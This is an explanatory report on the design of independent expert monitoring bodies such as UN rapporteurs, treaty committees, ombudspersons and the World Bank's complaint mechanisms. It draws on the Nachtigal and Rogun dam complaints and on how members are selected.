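# The design of independent expert monitoring bodies in international institutions

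## What is an independent expert monitoring body, and why do states create one?

An independent expert monitoring body is a person or committee that examines conduct or evidence for an international institution and reports on it, without acting for any state. Such bodies monitor human rights treaties, drug control, labour standards, UN sanctions and, since 2026, the science of artificial intelligence. Few can issue binding orders. Governments set them up, receive their reports and often help choose their members, but are not allowed to tell them what to conclude.

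In 2005 four experts of this kind declined to go to the United States detention camp at Guantánamo Bay because of the restrictions on their visit (Smith 2011, *The possibilities of an independent special rapporteur scheme*). Leandro Despouy, Paul Hunt and Manfred Nowak were special rapporteurs, unpaid individuals who report to the UN on a human rights theme or a country, and Leila Zerrougui chaired a UN working group on detention. The United States could decide whether to let them in and on what terms, but it could not make them accept those terms.

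### What "personal capacity" means

The closest thing to an official definition comes from the International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of lawyers that works on codifying international law. In its work on treaty interpretation, the Commission had to say how much weight an expert committee's reading of a treaty carries. Its Conclusion 13 defines an "expert treaty body" as one that consists of experts "serving in their personal capacity", is established by a treaty, and is not an organ of an international organisation. The same text appears in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018).

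In the Commission's commentary, "personal capacity" means that members take no instructions when they act as members. Legally, the Commission therefore treats a finding by a committee of government delegates as a joint act of their states, but not a finding by a committee of experts. A government that does not reply to an expert committee's finding has not thereby agreed to it. The United Nations' *Guidelines on the independence and impartiality of treaty body members*, which the chairs of the UN human rights committees endorsed in 2012, state that members cannot be independent and impartial unless they serve as individuals.

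A rule against instructions does not stop a government from pressuring its own citizen. Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, was special rapporteur of a UN sub-commission on discrimination and minorities when Romania and the UN disagreed over whether the convention on UN privileges and immunities protected him. The dispute led to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of December 1989, *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges*. Romania argued that an expert gained protection only on starting to travel for the mission, and that at home the protection covered only activities that were part of the mission. If the court had accepted this argument, a government could have left an expert unprotected by keeping the expert at home. The judges unanimously held that the convention did apply to Mazilu. The court extended the protection to missions that need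 no travel and to experts in their own countries, and left it to the UN to decide whether to keep a particular rapporteur.

The Commission's definition is narrower than the subject of this report. It leaves out the International Labour Organization's committee of experts, 20 jurists who examine government reports on labour conventions, and the UN's Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, because each is an organ of its organisation. The Commission excluded such bodies for consistency, since its project dealt with the practice of organisations separately, but it allowed that its reasoning about the included bodies might extend to the excluded ones. The distinction matters little for questions of design. The labour committee, which dates from 1926, and the Committee against Torture both review and comment on governments' reports about themselves, so the broader term "independent expert monitoring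 body" covers both.

### The main types

| Type | Whom or what it watches | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert committee | States that have joined a treaty | Observations on state reports, views on complaints, general comments on the treaty | Committee against Torture |
| Single rapporteur | One country, or one theme across all countries | Public reports, some of them after visits | Special rapporteur on the right to food |
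| Ombudsperson | An institution's treatment of people who complain about it | Findings or recommendations that the office cannot enforce | Ombudsperson for the Security Council's Islamic State and Al-Qaida sanctions list |
| Panel of experts | States, companies and people who may be breaking UN sanctions | Investigative reports to a sanctions committee | Panel on North Korea, 2009–2024 |
| Scientific assessment panel | The evidence on a subject, not anyone's conduct | Assessments of what researchers know | The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI |

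An ombudsperson forms a view on a complaint, whereas a mediator helps the two sides reach their own settlement. The scientific panel fits this group least well, since it accuses nobody. It belongs here because governments can have as much at stake in its conclusions as in any finding about their conduct.

Many independent experts monitor human rights. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, counted 172 experts on ten treaty committees in its 2015 handbook for members. Smith counted a further 35 individuals with mandates as rapporteurs or similar experts as of August 2010, eight of whom each covered a single country, alongside four working groups.

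Three neighbouring institutions do similar work by different means, and courts are the closest. *Agents or Trustees?* (Alter 2008), a study of why states obey or fail to control international judges, uses five criteria for an international court: it is a permanent institution, its judges are independent, at least one side in its disputes is a state or an international organisation, its rules of procedure are fixed in advance, and its decisions are binding. Alter counted 26 such courts, up from seven in 1985. A treaty committee that hears complaints can look much like a court, except that its conclusions lack binding force. Treaties call these conclusions "views" or "recommendations", among other names, and the International Law Commission treats such wording as a clear sign, in most cases, that they are not binding.

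In peer review, governments examine each other. The Universal Periodic Review, a procedure of the UN Human Rights Council, is a peer review covering all human rights. The documents for each review include the rapporteurs' reports, but the questions come from delegates of other states, who have alliances to protect.

Independent experts also differ from staff inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors are salaried employees with a chain of command, laboratories and, under safeguards agreements, rights of access. A special rapporteur usually has another job, gives the UN around 45 days a year (often more) and needs an invitation to enter a country. In 2010 only about 68 states had a standing invitation in place. But the rapporteur is more independent of the organisation, with no salary to lose and no superior to report to.

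### Why create a watcher one cannot direct?

Governments may help set up their own critics, odd as that seems, for the same reasons they delegate other tasks. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) lists the usual ones: to make their promises believable, to get information and expertise they lack, to have someone fill in the details of rules as problems come up, and to avoid blame for unpopular policies. The paper is mainly about European regulators, courts and central banks, but it applies the same list to states that delegate tasks to international organisations.

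Filling in a treaty's rules is the least important reason to create a monitor, although a committee's general comments on its treaty come close to doing this. The need for information is a much stronger reason, because no foreign ministry can observe how every other party treats its prisoners, and none would rely on what the others report about themselves. States also want assurance that others will keep their promises. A treaty is worth little to its members if each suspects the rest of cheating, so even a state that dislikes scrutiny may accept it in order to have the others scrutinized too. Avoiding blame is the least admirable motive, but probably not the rarest. A minister who would rather not accuse an ally can let a rapporteur do it.

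These motives require different designs. An expert whom states control tightly can still supply them with technical information, but cannot make their promises believable, because outsiders will assume that the report contains what its sponsors wanted. Thatcher and Stone Sweet therefore predict that the creators will hand over more power and keep weaker controls the more they want to commit themselves in advance, and will keep stronger controls the more they want a range of options to pick from later.

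It also matters whom the delegation binds. In a separate article on courts, Alter (2008) distinguishes delegation that binds the delegating states from delegation that binds others, and finds the second kind more common and less of a threat to sovereignty. If the same is true of monitors, governments would probably be more generous to a panel that investigates sanctions-breakers elsewhere than to a committee that examines the governments themselves.

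### Agents and trustees

Political scientists have two main accounts of what happens once the body exists. The older one comes from economics and treats the states as a "principal" and the body as their "agent". Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can revoke. The principal then faces "agency slack", independent action it does not want. This can be shirking, where the agent does as little as possible, or slippage, where it steers policy towards its own preferences. States respond by screening candidates, monitoring the work and punishing what they dislike, which takes effort and resources even when the agent is loyal.

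Hawkins and colleagues separate two things that people often run together. Discretion is the leeway the principal writes into the contract: it names a goal and leaves the method open. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains after all the controls have done their work. Thatcher and Stone Sweet express a similar idea as a subtraction:

zone of discretion = powers delegated − instruments of control available to the principal

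This can't be quantified, but it explains how a body with a broad mandate can have little room to act independently. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could largely choose which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

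The rival account starts from Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*. As Alter reports it, Majone argues that a politician who wants others to believe a commitment should delegate to someone whose values visibly differ from the politician's own, make that person highly independent and then not interfere. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, a comparison of regulators with central banks, describes this as a breach of the "ally principle", the rule in agency theory that one delegates to people who share one's preferences.

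Alter calls such an actor a trustee and defines it by three features. States select trustees for their personal or professional reputation, give them authority to decide by their own best judgement or professional standards, and have them act for a beneficiary other than the states themselves. For a human rights committee, the beneficiary would be the people the treaty protects. A trustee therefore has some authority of its own, in addition to what states give it, and may value its reputation more than reappointment.

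Appointments are political on both the agency and the trustee account, and Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, tested agency hypotheses on the appointment of World Trade Organization judges. On the agency account, the threat of losing a post, a budget or part of a mandate then keeps the body in line, often without being spoken. On the trustee account, such threats have little effect, and states will instead try to persuade the trustee, discredit its decision publicly or take the matter elsewhere. Thatcher and Stone Sweet add that the two could be told apart over time, because an agent's output should shift when governments' preferences change, and a trustee's should shift much less.

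The evidence is inconclusive. Alter examines two cases in which international courts ruled against powerful states despite clear threats, which is hard to reconcile with tight control. But the agency account is difficult to refute, as Alter also complains, because a body that never offends its principals may be independent and agree with them, or may be afraid of them. Scholars have used the theory to argue both that the European Court of Justice is controlled, since its judges need reappointment, and that it is autonomous, since changing European rules takes unanimity. Franchino (2002) analysed 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the European Commission, and found that legal constraints were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. One would expect the reverse if, as Majone argues, governments that want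 credibility give up control.

The trustee account has one clear strength when applied to monitors. A committee without binding powers depends on being believed, so both its members and its sponsors lose if it looks captured. But Alter's confidence that threats will fail rests partly on how hard it is for many states to agree on punishing a court. That difficulty protects a body that continues until states act against it, but not one whose mandate expires unless they renew it. The Human Rights Council approves thematic mandates for three years and country mandates for one, so a country rapporteur needs the Council's support again every year, and disagreement among states puts the mandate at risk.

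### Three kinds of independence

Much of the confusion about these bodies comes from using "independent" to describe people, offices and judgements without distinguishing between them. A person is independent if they take no instructions and have no employer or interest that pulls them towards a particular answer. An office is independent if it has secure funding, its own staff and fixed tenure. A judgement is independent if it follows from the evidence and not from a guess about who will be angry. Statutes can provide for independent people and offices, but they can only make independent judgement more likely.

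The special rapporteurs have independence of judgement but little institutional independence. Their code of conduct requires them to work "free from any kind of extraneous influence", and they draw no UN salary. But the Council, a political body made up of states, approves their appointment, decides whether the mandate continues and can end it, while OHCHR organises and pays for their official visits. Some have accepted outside money to do more, and the donors may expect something in return. Yet the four who refused the Guantánamo visit, with almost no budget or security of tenure, exercised their own judgement against the wishes of the UN's most powerful member.

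By contrast, Romania could not remove Mazilu from his post, because only the UN could decide whether to retain him. But he was still personally vulnerable, because he lived under a government that disputed his protection.

A well-designed office can also go to someone few people would trust. The Council's rules exclude anyone who currently holds a decision-making position in a government or another organisation. As Smith points out, the rules still allow diplomats, retired heads of government and serving officials in lesser posts. Any of them might be fair, but the states and victims who have to rely on the report cannot easily tell.

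## How does an ombudsperson differ from a mediator?

An ombudsperson's job includes judging whether a complaint is justified, but a mediator should not announce such a judgement. Both need independence, the ombudsperson to reach conclusions that a powerful institution may dislike, and the mediator so that both sides will speak openly to someone who favours neither.

| | Mediator | Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|
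| What question does the work answer? | The parties' own: what would settle this? | The complainant's and the public's: did the institution act properly? |
| Must the other side consent? | Yes, and it can leave at any time | No |
| Does the work produce a finding? | No | Yes, unless the institution puts things right first |
| What does the public see? | An outline, plus whatever the parties agree to release | Normally the findings and the institution's reply |
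| What ends the case? | An agreement, a withdrawal or a deadline | A decision or report, or a correction by the institution |
| Whose interests count? | Those of the people at the table | Also those of people who never complained |

Development banks call the ombudsperson's kind of work compliance review, an inquiry into whether an institution has followed its own rules. The World Bank Group has two complaint systems, and each offers both compliance review and mediation. For loans and guarantees to governments, the Inspection Panel handles compliance review, and a separate Dispute Resolution Service, which the Board added in 2020, handles mediation. The Panel, founded in 1993, has three members, who serve one term and cannot work for the Group afterwards. For private-sector projects, a single office founded in 1999, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), does both. CAO covers the International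 Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in companies, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investors.

### A dam complaint in mediation

Nachtigal is a 420-megawatt hydropower project on the Sanaga river in Cameroon, estimated to cost €1.1 billion. IFC and MIGA supported it, and the World Bank approved a guarantee of up to $300 million, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Report and Recommendation* (2022). In April 2022 a network of Cameroonian organisations complained to CAO on behalf of nearby communities. According to CAO's *Cameroon* case record, the complaint was that fishermen, sand workers and fish traders had lost income, that compensation was late and insufficient, and that the project had destroyed sacred sites. The villagers also complained to the World Bank and the African Development Bank.

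At the World Bank, anyone who wants an investigation or mediation must first file a request with the Inspection Panel, and the Bank offers mediation only once its Board has approved an investigation. The Board approved one in the villagers' case on 19 October 2022. By 1 December the villagers and the borrower had both agreed to mediation, and the investigation went on hold.

The World Bank Accountability Mechanism's *Notice of Dispute Resolution Agreement* (2024) describes the talks in case 22/03/DRS. The three banks' complaint offices agreed to run a single mediation, but did not sign the memorandum for it until April 2023. A mediator from the World Bank's service worked alongside a Cameroonian mediator from CAO. The villagers chose ten representatives and five alternates, and the dam company formed its own team. The two sides agreed on the scope of the talks, the role of advisers and a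 duty of confidentiality. In September 2023 they signed an interim agreement on sacred sites, local suppliers, jobs and other matters, and a joint committee monitored its implementation. They needed a six-month extension to settle the rest, and signed the final agreement on 30 May 2024, a day before the last deadline.

Outsiders know only the headings of that agreement, which include support for people who fish, sell fish or dig sand, benefits for whole communities, help for pupils, and health and environmental projects. The villagers' representatives confirmed that it dealt with their concerns to their satisfaction, though outsiders cannot check whether the sums are adequate. CAO recorded in March 2026 that the parties were still meeting regularly and making progress in carrying out the agreement, which is modest evidence that it was genuine.

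The parties to these talks were the villagers and the borrower, with the company acting for the Cameroonian side. The World Bank was not a party, though from January 2024 one representative of the lenders could attend as an observer. Under the rules, a signed agreement closed the case, so the Panel closed its own file (case 158) without deciding whether the Bank had broken its policies. The agreement may have been an excellent trade for the villagers, but people near the next dam did not learn whether the Bank had supervised this one properly.

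### The same complaint in compliance review

If the talks had collapsed, the investigation that the Board had already approved would have begun without anyone's further consent. It would have examined the World Bank's conduct, not the company's. Under the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), the Panel examines only whether the Bank seriously failed to follow its own policies in designing, appraising or supervising a project, and whether that failure caused all or part of the harm.

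A complaint filed under those rules would go through these steps:

1. Two or more affected people file a request, after they or someone else have raised the problem with Bank staff.
2. The Panel decides within 15 business days whether to register the request, turn it down or ask for more information.
3. Management has 21 business days to respond, and the Panel another 21 to recommend for or against an investigation, usually after a visit.
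4. The Board approves or refuses. If it approves, the villagers and the borrower have up to 30 business days to choose mediation instead.
5. If they do not, the Panel publishes an investigation plan within six weeks. It then reads the Bank's files, interviews staff and visits the site, aiming to finish in six months. It cannot halt construction meanwhile.
6. The report goes to the Board, and Management has six weeks to propose an action plan.
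7. The Board decides whether to approve the plan. The Bank publishes the report and Management's response within two weeks of that meeting.

The villagers may read the report early so that they can take an informed part when Management consults them on the remedy. They may read it at the Bank's country office on two consecutive working days, after signing a confidentiality agreement, and may not copy it. Management still writes the plan, and it needs the borrower's agreement to any action that the borrower must help carry out. The villagers can therefore get a weak remedy even if the Panel upholds every point in their complaint. The Panel can later check whether Management has kept its promises only if the Board approves.

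CAO puts the steps in a different order. Under the policy IFC/MIGA (2021) adopted for it, the villagers and the company choose between mediation and compliance review during an initial assessment, before anyone has decided whether the case merits an investigation. If either side refuses mediation, the complaint goes to compliance review. If mediation fails, the complaint goes there once at least one complainant agrees, though CAO can waive this requirement where it knows of concerns about reprisals. CAO then has 45 business days, or 65 in exceptional circumstances, to appraise whether to investigate. A draft investigation report is due within a year of the appraisal's publication. It includes recommendations for remedying the harm, whereas the Panel's reports contain findings and leave the remedy to Management.

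The order of steps affects how hard the villagers can bargain. At the World Bank, an approved investigation will go ahead if the talks fail, whereas at CAO the villagers have only the prospect of an appraisal. Both offices examine the lender, so the threat to the company is indirect, but a lender that expects criticism has reason to press its client to settle.

The two offices also differ in who can stop an investigation. CAO's director general decides whether to investigate. Management can ask the Board to overturn that decision only on narrow technical grounds. If the Board does nothing within ten business days, the decision stands, unless the Board extends the deadline. This is a reversed default, a rule by which a recommendation takes effect unless the political body acts to stop it. The Panel's recommendations also take effect if no director objects, but a single director can ask for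 a discussion, and the Board may then reconsider whether the complaint is eligible.

Early in 2025, people living downstream of the Rogun dam project in Tajikistan complained that it would reduce and degrade the water reaching Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. The World Bank Inspection Panel recommended an investigation in June (case 175), according to its *Sustainable Financing for Rogun Hydropower Project (P181029) and Technical Assistance*. On 11 November the Board held that the request was ineligible, and the Panel closed the case. The rule requires at least two affected people "in the Borrower's territory", and these complainants lived across the border. The wording supports the Board's decision. The Panel relied on its own precedents for downstream harm, and it had the better argument about the purpose of the procedure, because rivers carry a dam's effects across borders. CAO's policy has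 no territorial test, so anyone who believes that a project harms or may harm them can complain.

Neither dam case led to a finding about the World Bank, because the parties settled at Nachtigal and the Board refused to let the Panel investigate at Rogun.

In the year to June 2025, CAO handled 63 cases in 26 countries and closed a record 18, five of them through mediated agreements, according to its annual report (CAO, 2025). IFC's action plans adopted 88 percent of CAO's compliance recommendations. That is a high rate for advice that CAO cannot enforce, though writing a recommendation into a plan is easier than carrying it out.

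### Ombudsmen who investigate and ombuds who do not

The compliance reviewer most closely resembles the classical ombudsman, an independent official, usually chosen by a parliament, who investigates complaints against public authorities. In 2019 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, adopted standards for such offices, known as the Venice Principles. Under these standards, an ombudsman should be able to open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, see all relevant documents and make recommendations. Officials should have a legal duty to reply within a reasonable time, but they need not follow the recommendations.

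The European Ombudsman works on this model. The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* records 3,490 new complaints, 54 percent more than the year before, and 492 new inquiries.

In 2024, the institution concerned settled the matter in 61.1 percent of the inquiries that the European Ombudsman closed, and the Ombudsman found maladministration in only 8.0 percent, according to the European Parliament's *Report on the annual report on the activities of the European Ombudsman* (2026). These settlements resemble mediation, but the Ombudsman does not need the institution's consent to open an inquiry, and the institution knows that the Ombudsman may criticise it publicly if it doesn't settle.

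In one such case, the European Investment Bank had refused to release its environmental and social assessment of a project in Nairobi. After the Ombudsman's inquiry, the bank said it would start publishing these assessments before its board decides on financing, for projects outside the EU that are likely to have a significant environmental impact. The complainant had wanted one document, but the change also benefited people near future projects. Two parties negotiating over the Nairobi assessment would have had little reason to ask for this wider change.

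The European Commission has been more stubborn over dangerous chemicals. It took an average of 14.5 months to prepare draft decisions on companies' applications to use them, against a legal deadline of three months. In 2024 the Ombudsman found maladministration and recommended changes, which the Commission did not make. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry the following year and repeated the criticism in public. When an institution refuses a recommendation, the Ombudsman can also send a special report to the European Parliament, which adds political pressure but cannot force the institution to comply. The Ombudsman sent one about the Commission's delays in answering requests for documents, and the Parliament approved it almost unanimously, but the Ombudsman was still dealing with similar long delays in 2025.

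Organisational ombuds have a similar title but a different job. They work inside a company, university or international body and help its staff with conflicts at work. The International Ombuds Association, their professional body, bases its standards on independence, impartiality, confidentiality and informality. An ombuds who follows these standards listens, explains the options and may carry messages between colleagues or mediate, but does not conduct formal investigations or rule on who was right. The UN Ombudsman and Mediation Services does this work for UN staff. A staff member who wants an official finding of harassment has to go to another office.

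An office's title is therefore a poor guide to what it does. The European Ombudsman investigates, the UN Ombudsman does not, and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman both investigates and mediates. People with a complaint would do better to ask whether the office will reach a finding and what it may do with the information they give it.

### One office or two?

People at the World Bank disagree about whether one body should both mediate and investigate. The first argument for separating the roles is that mediation depends on confidentiality. Suppose the company's negotiator admits in a private session that its survey missed a fishing camp. The admission could lead to a settlement, but no sensible negotiator would make it if an investigator in the same body might use it later. The villagers also have information to protect, such as which families would accept a lower offer.

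The World Bank strictly separates mediation from investigation. Under its *Accountability Mechanism Dispute Resolution Service Operating Procedures* (2025), members and staff of the Panel may not discuss the case with the parties or the mediation staff during the talks. Investigators may not later rely on information that emerged solely in the mediation. The Panel's own rules are stricter. Read literally, they would bar investigators from using any information disclosed in the mediation, even if it is also in the Bank's files. This separation means that investigators may have to start from scratch after 18 months of talks.

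CAO separates mediation from investigation less strictly than the World Bank does, at least on paper. Its policy requires confidentiality terms in mediators' contracts, but the chapter on dispute resolution has no equivalent ban on passing information to investigators. Mediation specialists also carry out the initial assessment, and issues they identify then can become part of a later compliance appraisal. This does not mean that CAO's investigators read the mediators' notes, but the rules give villagers and companies less assurance that they won't.

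Pressure to settle is a subtler problem. An agreement closes a file and pleases everyone who signed it, while an investigation may embarrass the institution that approves the office's budget. A director who runs both functions could therefore favour mediation without giving an order. Only five of the 18 cases CAO closed in 2025 ended in mediated agreements, which does not suggest that it pushes everything into mediation, though the figures don't measure how free the villagers in those five cases felt to refuse.

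The two sides in a mediation rarely bargain as equals. At Nachtigal, ten village representatives faced the builders of a billion-euro dam in which their own government held shares. The mediators ran training sessions, and PeaceNexus' *Compliance Advisor Ombudsman* reports that CAO has since developed a toolkit to help mediators deal with mistrust and power imbalances, and tested it in real cases in 2025. Under the World Bank's rules, though, each side pays for its own advisers, which a power company can easily afford but a fishing village may not. An investigator can partly offset this imbalance by finding evidence that the villagers could not have obtained, but a mediator who did the same for one side would no longer be neutral.

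The hardest objection to answer is that a settlement binds and benefits only those who join it, while many breaches harm other people. CAO brought to light alleged child sexual abuse linked to an education company in which IFC had invested, according to Devex's *What World Bank reforms mean for its watchdog*, and a media investigation accused IFC of trying to hinder CAO's inquiry. A private agreement between the company and a few families, however generous, would have been the wrong way to end the case because other children might have been at risk. CAO's director general can start an appraisal without a complaint when the possible harm is particularly severe, the problem is systemic or people are afraid to come forward. The Inspection Panel has no such power, which Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration* calls "a significant gap in its policy".

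Defenders of a single office reply that most villagers do not care which function they need. They want one place to complain, staff who can explain both routes, and an investigation if talks fail. The Nachtigal case supports this view, because the villagers had to complain to three offices. A single office can still keep the functions apart by assigning different staff to each and forbidding them to pass on what they hear in confidence. Some offices do not have separate teams. At the complaints mechanism shared by the German, Dutch and French development finance institutions DEG, FMO and Proparco, one panel of three experts both reviews compliance and facilitates dispute resolution, according to its annual report, ICM (2026).

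The reply is convincing on access but weaker on trust. Staff can keep information from one another, but the person in charge of both sides can still decide where the money and the best people go. At CAO that person also decides whether to investigate, subject only to a narrow review by the Board. On balance, CAO's record suggests that one office can do both jobs without one dominating the other. A written ban like the World Bank's would make the arrangement safer with almost no drawbacks.

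### The merger of 2026

The World Bank Group has moved first towards separating these functions and then towards combining them. In January 2025 its Board reorganised the World Bank's mechanism so that the Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service became parallel bodies, each reporting directly to the Board. Both issued new procedures that November. By then the Group was consulting on whether to merge the two with CAO, and the Boards approved the merger on 8 June 2026. World Bank Group (2026) announced that a single mechanism under a vice president will handle compliance, dispute resolution and advice, and will report to the Boards rather than to management. Until then, the existing offices will continue under their present rules.

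Critics see a threat to the watchdogs' independence. Urgewald's *CSO Statement on Merger* (2026), a joint text by civil society organisations, argues that the Panel and CAO have given the Bank "a credible claim to accountability and legitimacy" that no publicity campaign could have produced. CAO's April 2026 comments on the task force's draft plan were more technical. CAO (2026) accepted that a shared web portal could make it simpler to file complaints, but urged caution about a proposed protocol for sharing information between the offices at intake.

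Much depends on rules that did not yet exist when the Boards voted. The Group has promised "non-regression", meaning that the new policy should not fall below the old ones, but the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) noted in July that the Group had not yet developed the policy framework. The new body will be stronger than either predecessor if it combines CAO's power to open its own cases and broader test of who may complain with the World Bank's ban on using mediation confidences. If it takes the weaker rule on each point, it will be unable to act without a complaint, will turn away people across a border and will make no firm promise about mediation confidences.

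### When each tool fits

Mediation suits a loss that the other side can remedy. A fisherman who has lost his income needs money, equipment or another livelihood, and a finding that a bank in Washington broke its resettlement policy does not by itself provide any of these. The people affected must be able to choose representatives they trust and to leave the mediation without losing their claim.

An investigation suits a complaint about conduct, particularly where the other side refuses to talk or the complainants are afraid to meet it. It also works better than mediation when the people with most at stake are too many or too scattered to negotiate. In 2025 a civil society organisation complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the writing of technical standards for AI. It objected that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who drafts the standards and do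 not publish minutes of their meetings. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry. A deal that satisfied this organisation would have done little for everyone else the standards are meant to protect. Someone who wants to come off a UN sanctions list also needs an ombudsperson to review the case, because they have nothing to offer the Security Council in a negotiation.

Many complaints, like Nachtigal, involve both a private loss and a public question. The World Bank's current procedures partly separate the two. If an agreement leaves out an issue that the Panel had marked for investigation, that issue goes back to the Panel. But if the agreement covers every issue, the case closes, even though the villagers and the borrower have no authority to excuse the Bank. A better rule would let the settlement end the villagers' claim and leave the Panel free to examine what the Bank did.

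## Who chooses the experts, and are the chosen ones independent?

Freedom to investigate is of little use if experts owe their seats to the governments they investigate. The UN's human rights committees come close to this, because governments nominate and elect the members who then question them. At other bodies, governments have less direct control over appointments because more people are involved in choosing the members.

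### Four routes to a seat

| Route | Who proposes candidates | Who checks them | Who decides | Who can block a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election by states (UN treaty bodies) | The candidate's government | Nobody | States in the treaty, by secret ballot | The home government, or other states by voting for rivals |
| Consultative group (UN special procedures) | Anyone, including the candidate | Five ambassadors | The Human Rights Council, on its president's proposal | The ambassadors, the president or the Council |
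| National list (Council of Europe anti-torture committee) | The country's parliamentary delegation, which submits three names | A sub-committee of parliamentarians | Governments, in the Committee of Ministers | The delegation, the parliamentarians or the ministers |
| Open call (EU climate advisory board) | The candidate | The organisation | Its head or board | The head or board |

About six months before an election to a treaty body, the UN Secretary-General invites the states in the treaty to nominate candidates. The convention on racial discrimination asks for experts "of high moral standing and acknowledged impartiality", and the other treaties also require independent experts. *Fundamental pillars of the UN human rights system* (Morris, 2020) notes that the treaties do not tell governments how to find such people. The UN circulates the candidates' names and CVs, and the states' delegates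 vote.

In May 2024, 16 candidates stood for nine seats on the Human Rights Committee, whose 18 experts monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 47th meeting* (2024), 171 states voted and 11 candidates passed the required majority of 86. Lithuania's candidate, with 94 votes, and Togo's, a sitting member with 91, still lost because nine others had more. Delegates need no reason to vote against a candidate, and nobody is responsible for rejecting unqualified ones. The committee on economic and social rights is elected by only the 54 members of the UN's Economic and Social Council. Ethiopia's candidate won 49 of their votes in April 2026, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *Ethiopian human rights expert elected* (2026).

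Anyone can apply to become a special rapporteur, so a government cannot exclude a critic by refusing to nominate them. Five ambassadors, one from each UN regional group, read the applications, interview a shortlist and rank the best candidates. The Human Rights Council's president, also an ambassador, proposes one candidate and must explain any departure from the ranking. The Council then approves or rejects the president's choice.

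Sixty-five people applied in early 2026 to be special rapporteur on human rights defenders, according to *Analysis of Mandate Holders Appointed during the 61st Session of the HRC* (2026) by GQUAL, which campaigns for gender parity in international posts. The ambassadors shortlisted four women and one man, and their first choice, Andrea Bolaños Vargas of Colombia, got the post. Diplomats make every decision in this process, but the candidate's own government has no formal veto.

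The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has used very different rules for its own bodies. *Reinforcing the selection processes for experts* (Cilevičs, 2013) compared four of them. The most demanding rules applied to the anti-torture committee, which inspects prisons and police cells. A country was supposed to advertise the post, consult public bodies and NGOs and, ideally, interview the shortlist. Its delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members are national parliamentarians, then put forward three names. A sub-committee of the Assembly could recommend rejecting the whole list; otherwise it sent a recommendation on the candidates to the Bureau, the Assembly's leadership. The Committee of Ministers then elected the member.

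Each government appointed its own member of the commission against racism, and the ministers could reject the choice only in specific cases. The ministers elected the members of the committee on national minorities from at least two names per state, and the members of the committee on social rights from one name per state. The Assembly had no role in choosing members of any of the three bodies.

An organisation can also advertise the seats and choose the experts itself. A management board appoints the EU's 15 climate advisers after an open selection, according to *The Institutional Design of Scientific Advisory Boards on Climate Change*. The World Health Organization (WHO) did something similar for a study of which foods cause the most disease. It invited nominated experts, and the chairs of its scientific task forces reviewed their CVs. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative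 Contributions of Food* reports that the organisers did not choose on publication records alone, because that would have excluded important groups of experts. They also barred the task force chairs from taking part.

An open call removes home governments' control over nominations, but it lets one office reject applicants in private. The head of an institution who needs governments' votes for a second term, or their money, has reason to avoid a candidate whom a large donor dislikes. For the UN AI Panel, the Secretary-General proposed names after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed the members.

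### Carraro's study of the treaty bodies

*Electing the Experts* (Carraro 2019) found the treaty bodies' overall level of independent expertise "surprisingly high", considering how political their elections are. Because the elections involve no screening, one would expect them to fill the committees with government loyalists. The study used an original survey and 40 semi-structured interviews to examine the formal rules and informal bargaining behind appointments. It also assessed the committees' expertise in human rights and their independence from the states that nominate and elect their members.

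In Maastricht University's *When states elect the experts*, Carraro summarises the result for general readers by describing how people involved with the committees perceive them. Most considered the committees' overall expertise and independence satisfactory but saw wide differences between members. They regarded academics as more objective than members with closer ties to government. When such differences became visible, they damaged the credibility of the committees as a whole. These perceptions are useful evidence because the people who hold them see the members at work. But they are weaker evidence than a test of what the committees write, because people who work in a system have some reason to think well of it.

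Carraro argues that a committee can be more independent than its members. The treaty bodies decide by consensus, so a member who wants to treat an ally leniently or a rival harshly has to persuade colleagues from countries that may have no stake. Recommendations that serve only one government therefore tend not to reach the final text.

Carraro's example is Ahmed Fathalla, a former Egyptian ambassador who chaired the Human Rights Committee. In October 2018, as the committee adopted its general comment on the right to life, Fathalla made anti-abortion statements that contradicted part of the text. Carraro infers that Fathalla was in the minority and that the need for consensus kept his view out of the comment. This is plausible, but it is an inference about private negotiations.

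The case also shows how easily people confuse independence with agreement. Nothing in it suggests that Egypt told Fathalla what to say, and a lawyer can hold such a view sincerely. Reiners (2019) argues that treaty body members should reflect different legal systems, because diversity allows pluralistic decisions. But according to Carraro, Reiners worries that members risk the institution's credibility when they publicly cast doubt on its decisions.

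### Officials, vote trading and thin competition

In 2012, 31 of the 171 treaty body members (18.1 percent) were serving diplomats or government officials and 49 were academics, according to the United Nations' *Background information on enhancing and strengthening the expertise and independence* (2012). In 2018, the Geneva Academy, a research institute, found that an average of 44 percent of members had a professional background in their state's executive branch. On the Committee on Migrant Workers, more than 80 percent of members were government representatives. Because the two counts used different definitions, they are not evidence that the share of officials rose.

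Ploton and Brooks (2022) found that all Chinese treaty body members of the previous ten years had long-standing ties to the executive, often through diplomacy. Their briefing for the NGO International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), *China and the UN Treaty Body System*, adds that the same is probably true of many other states' nominees.

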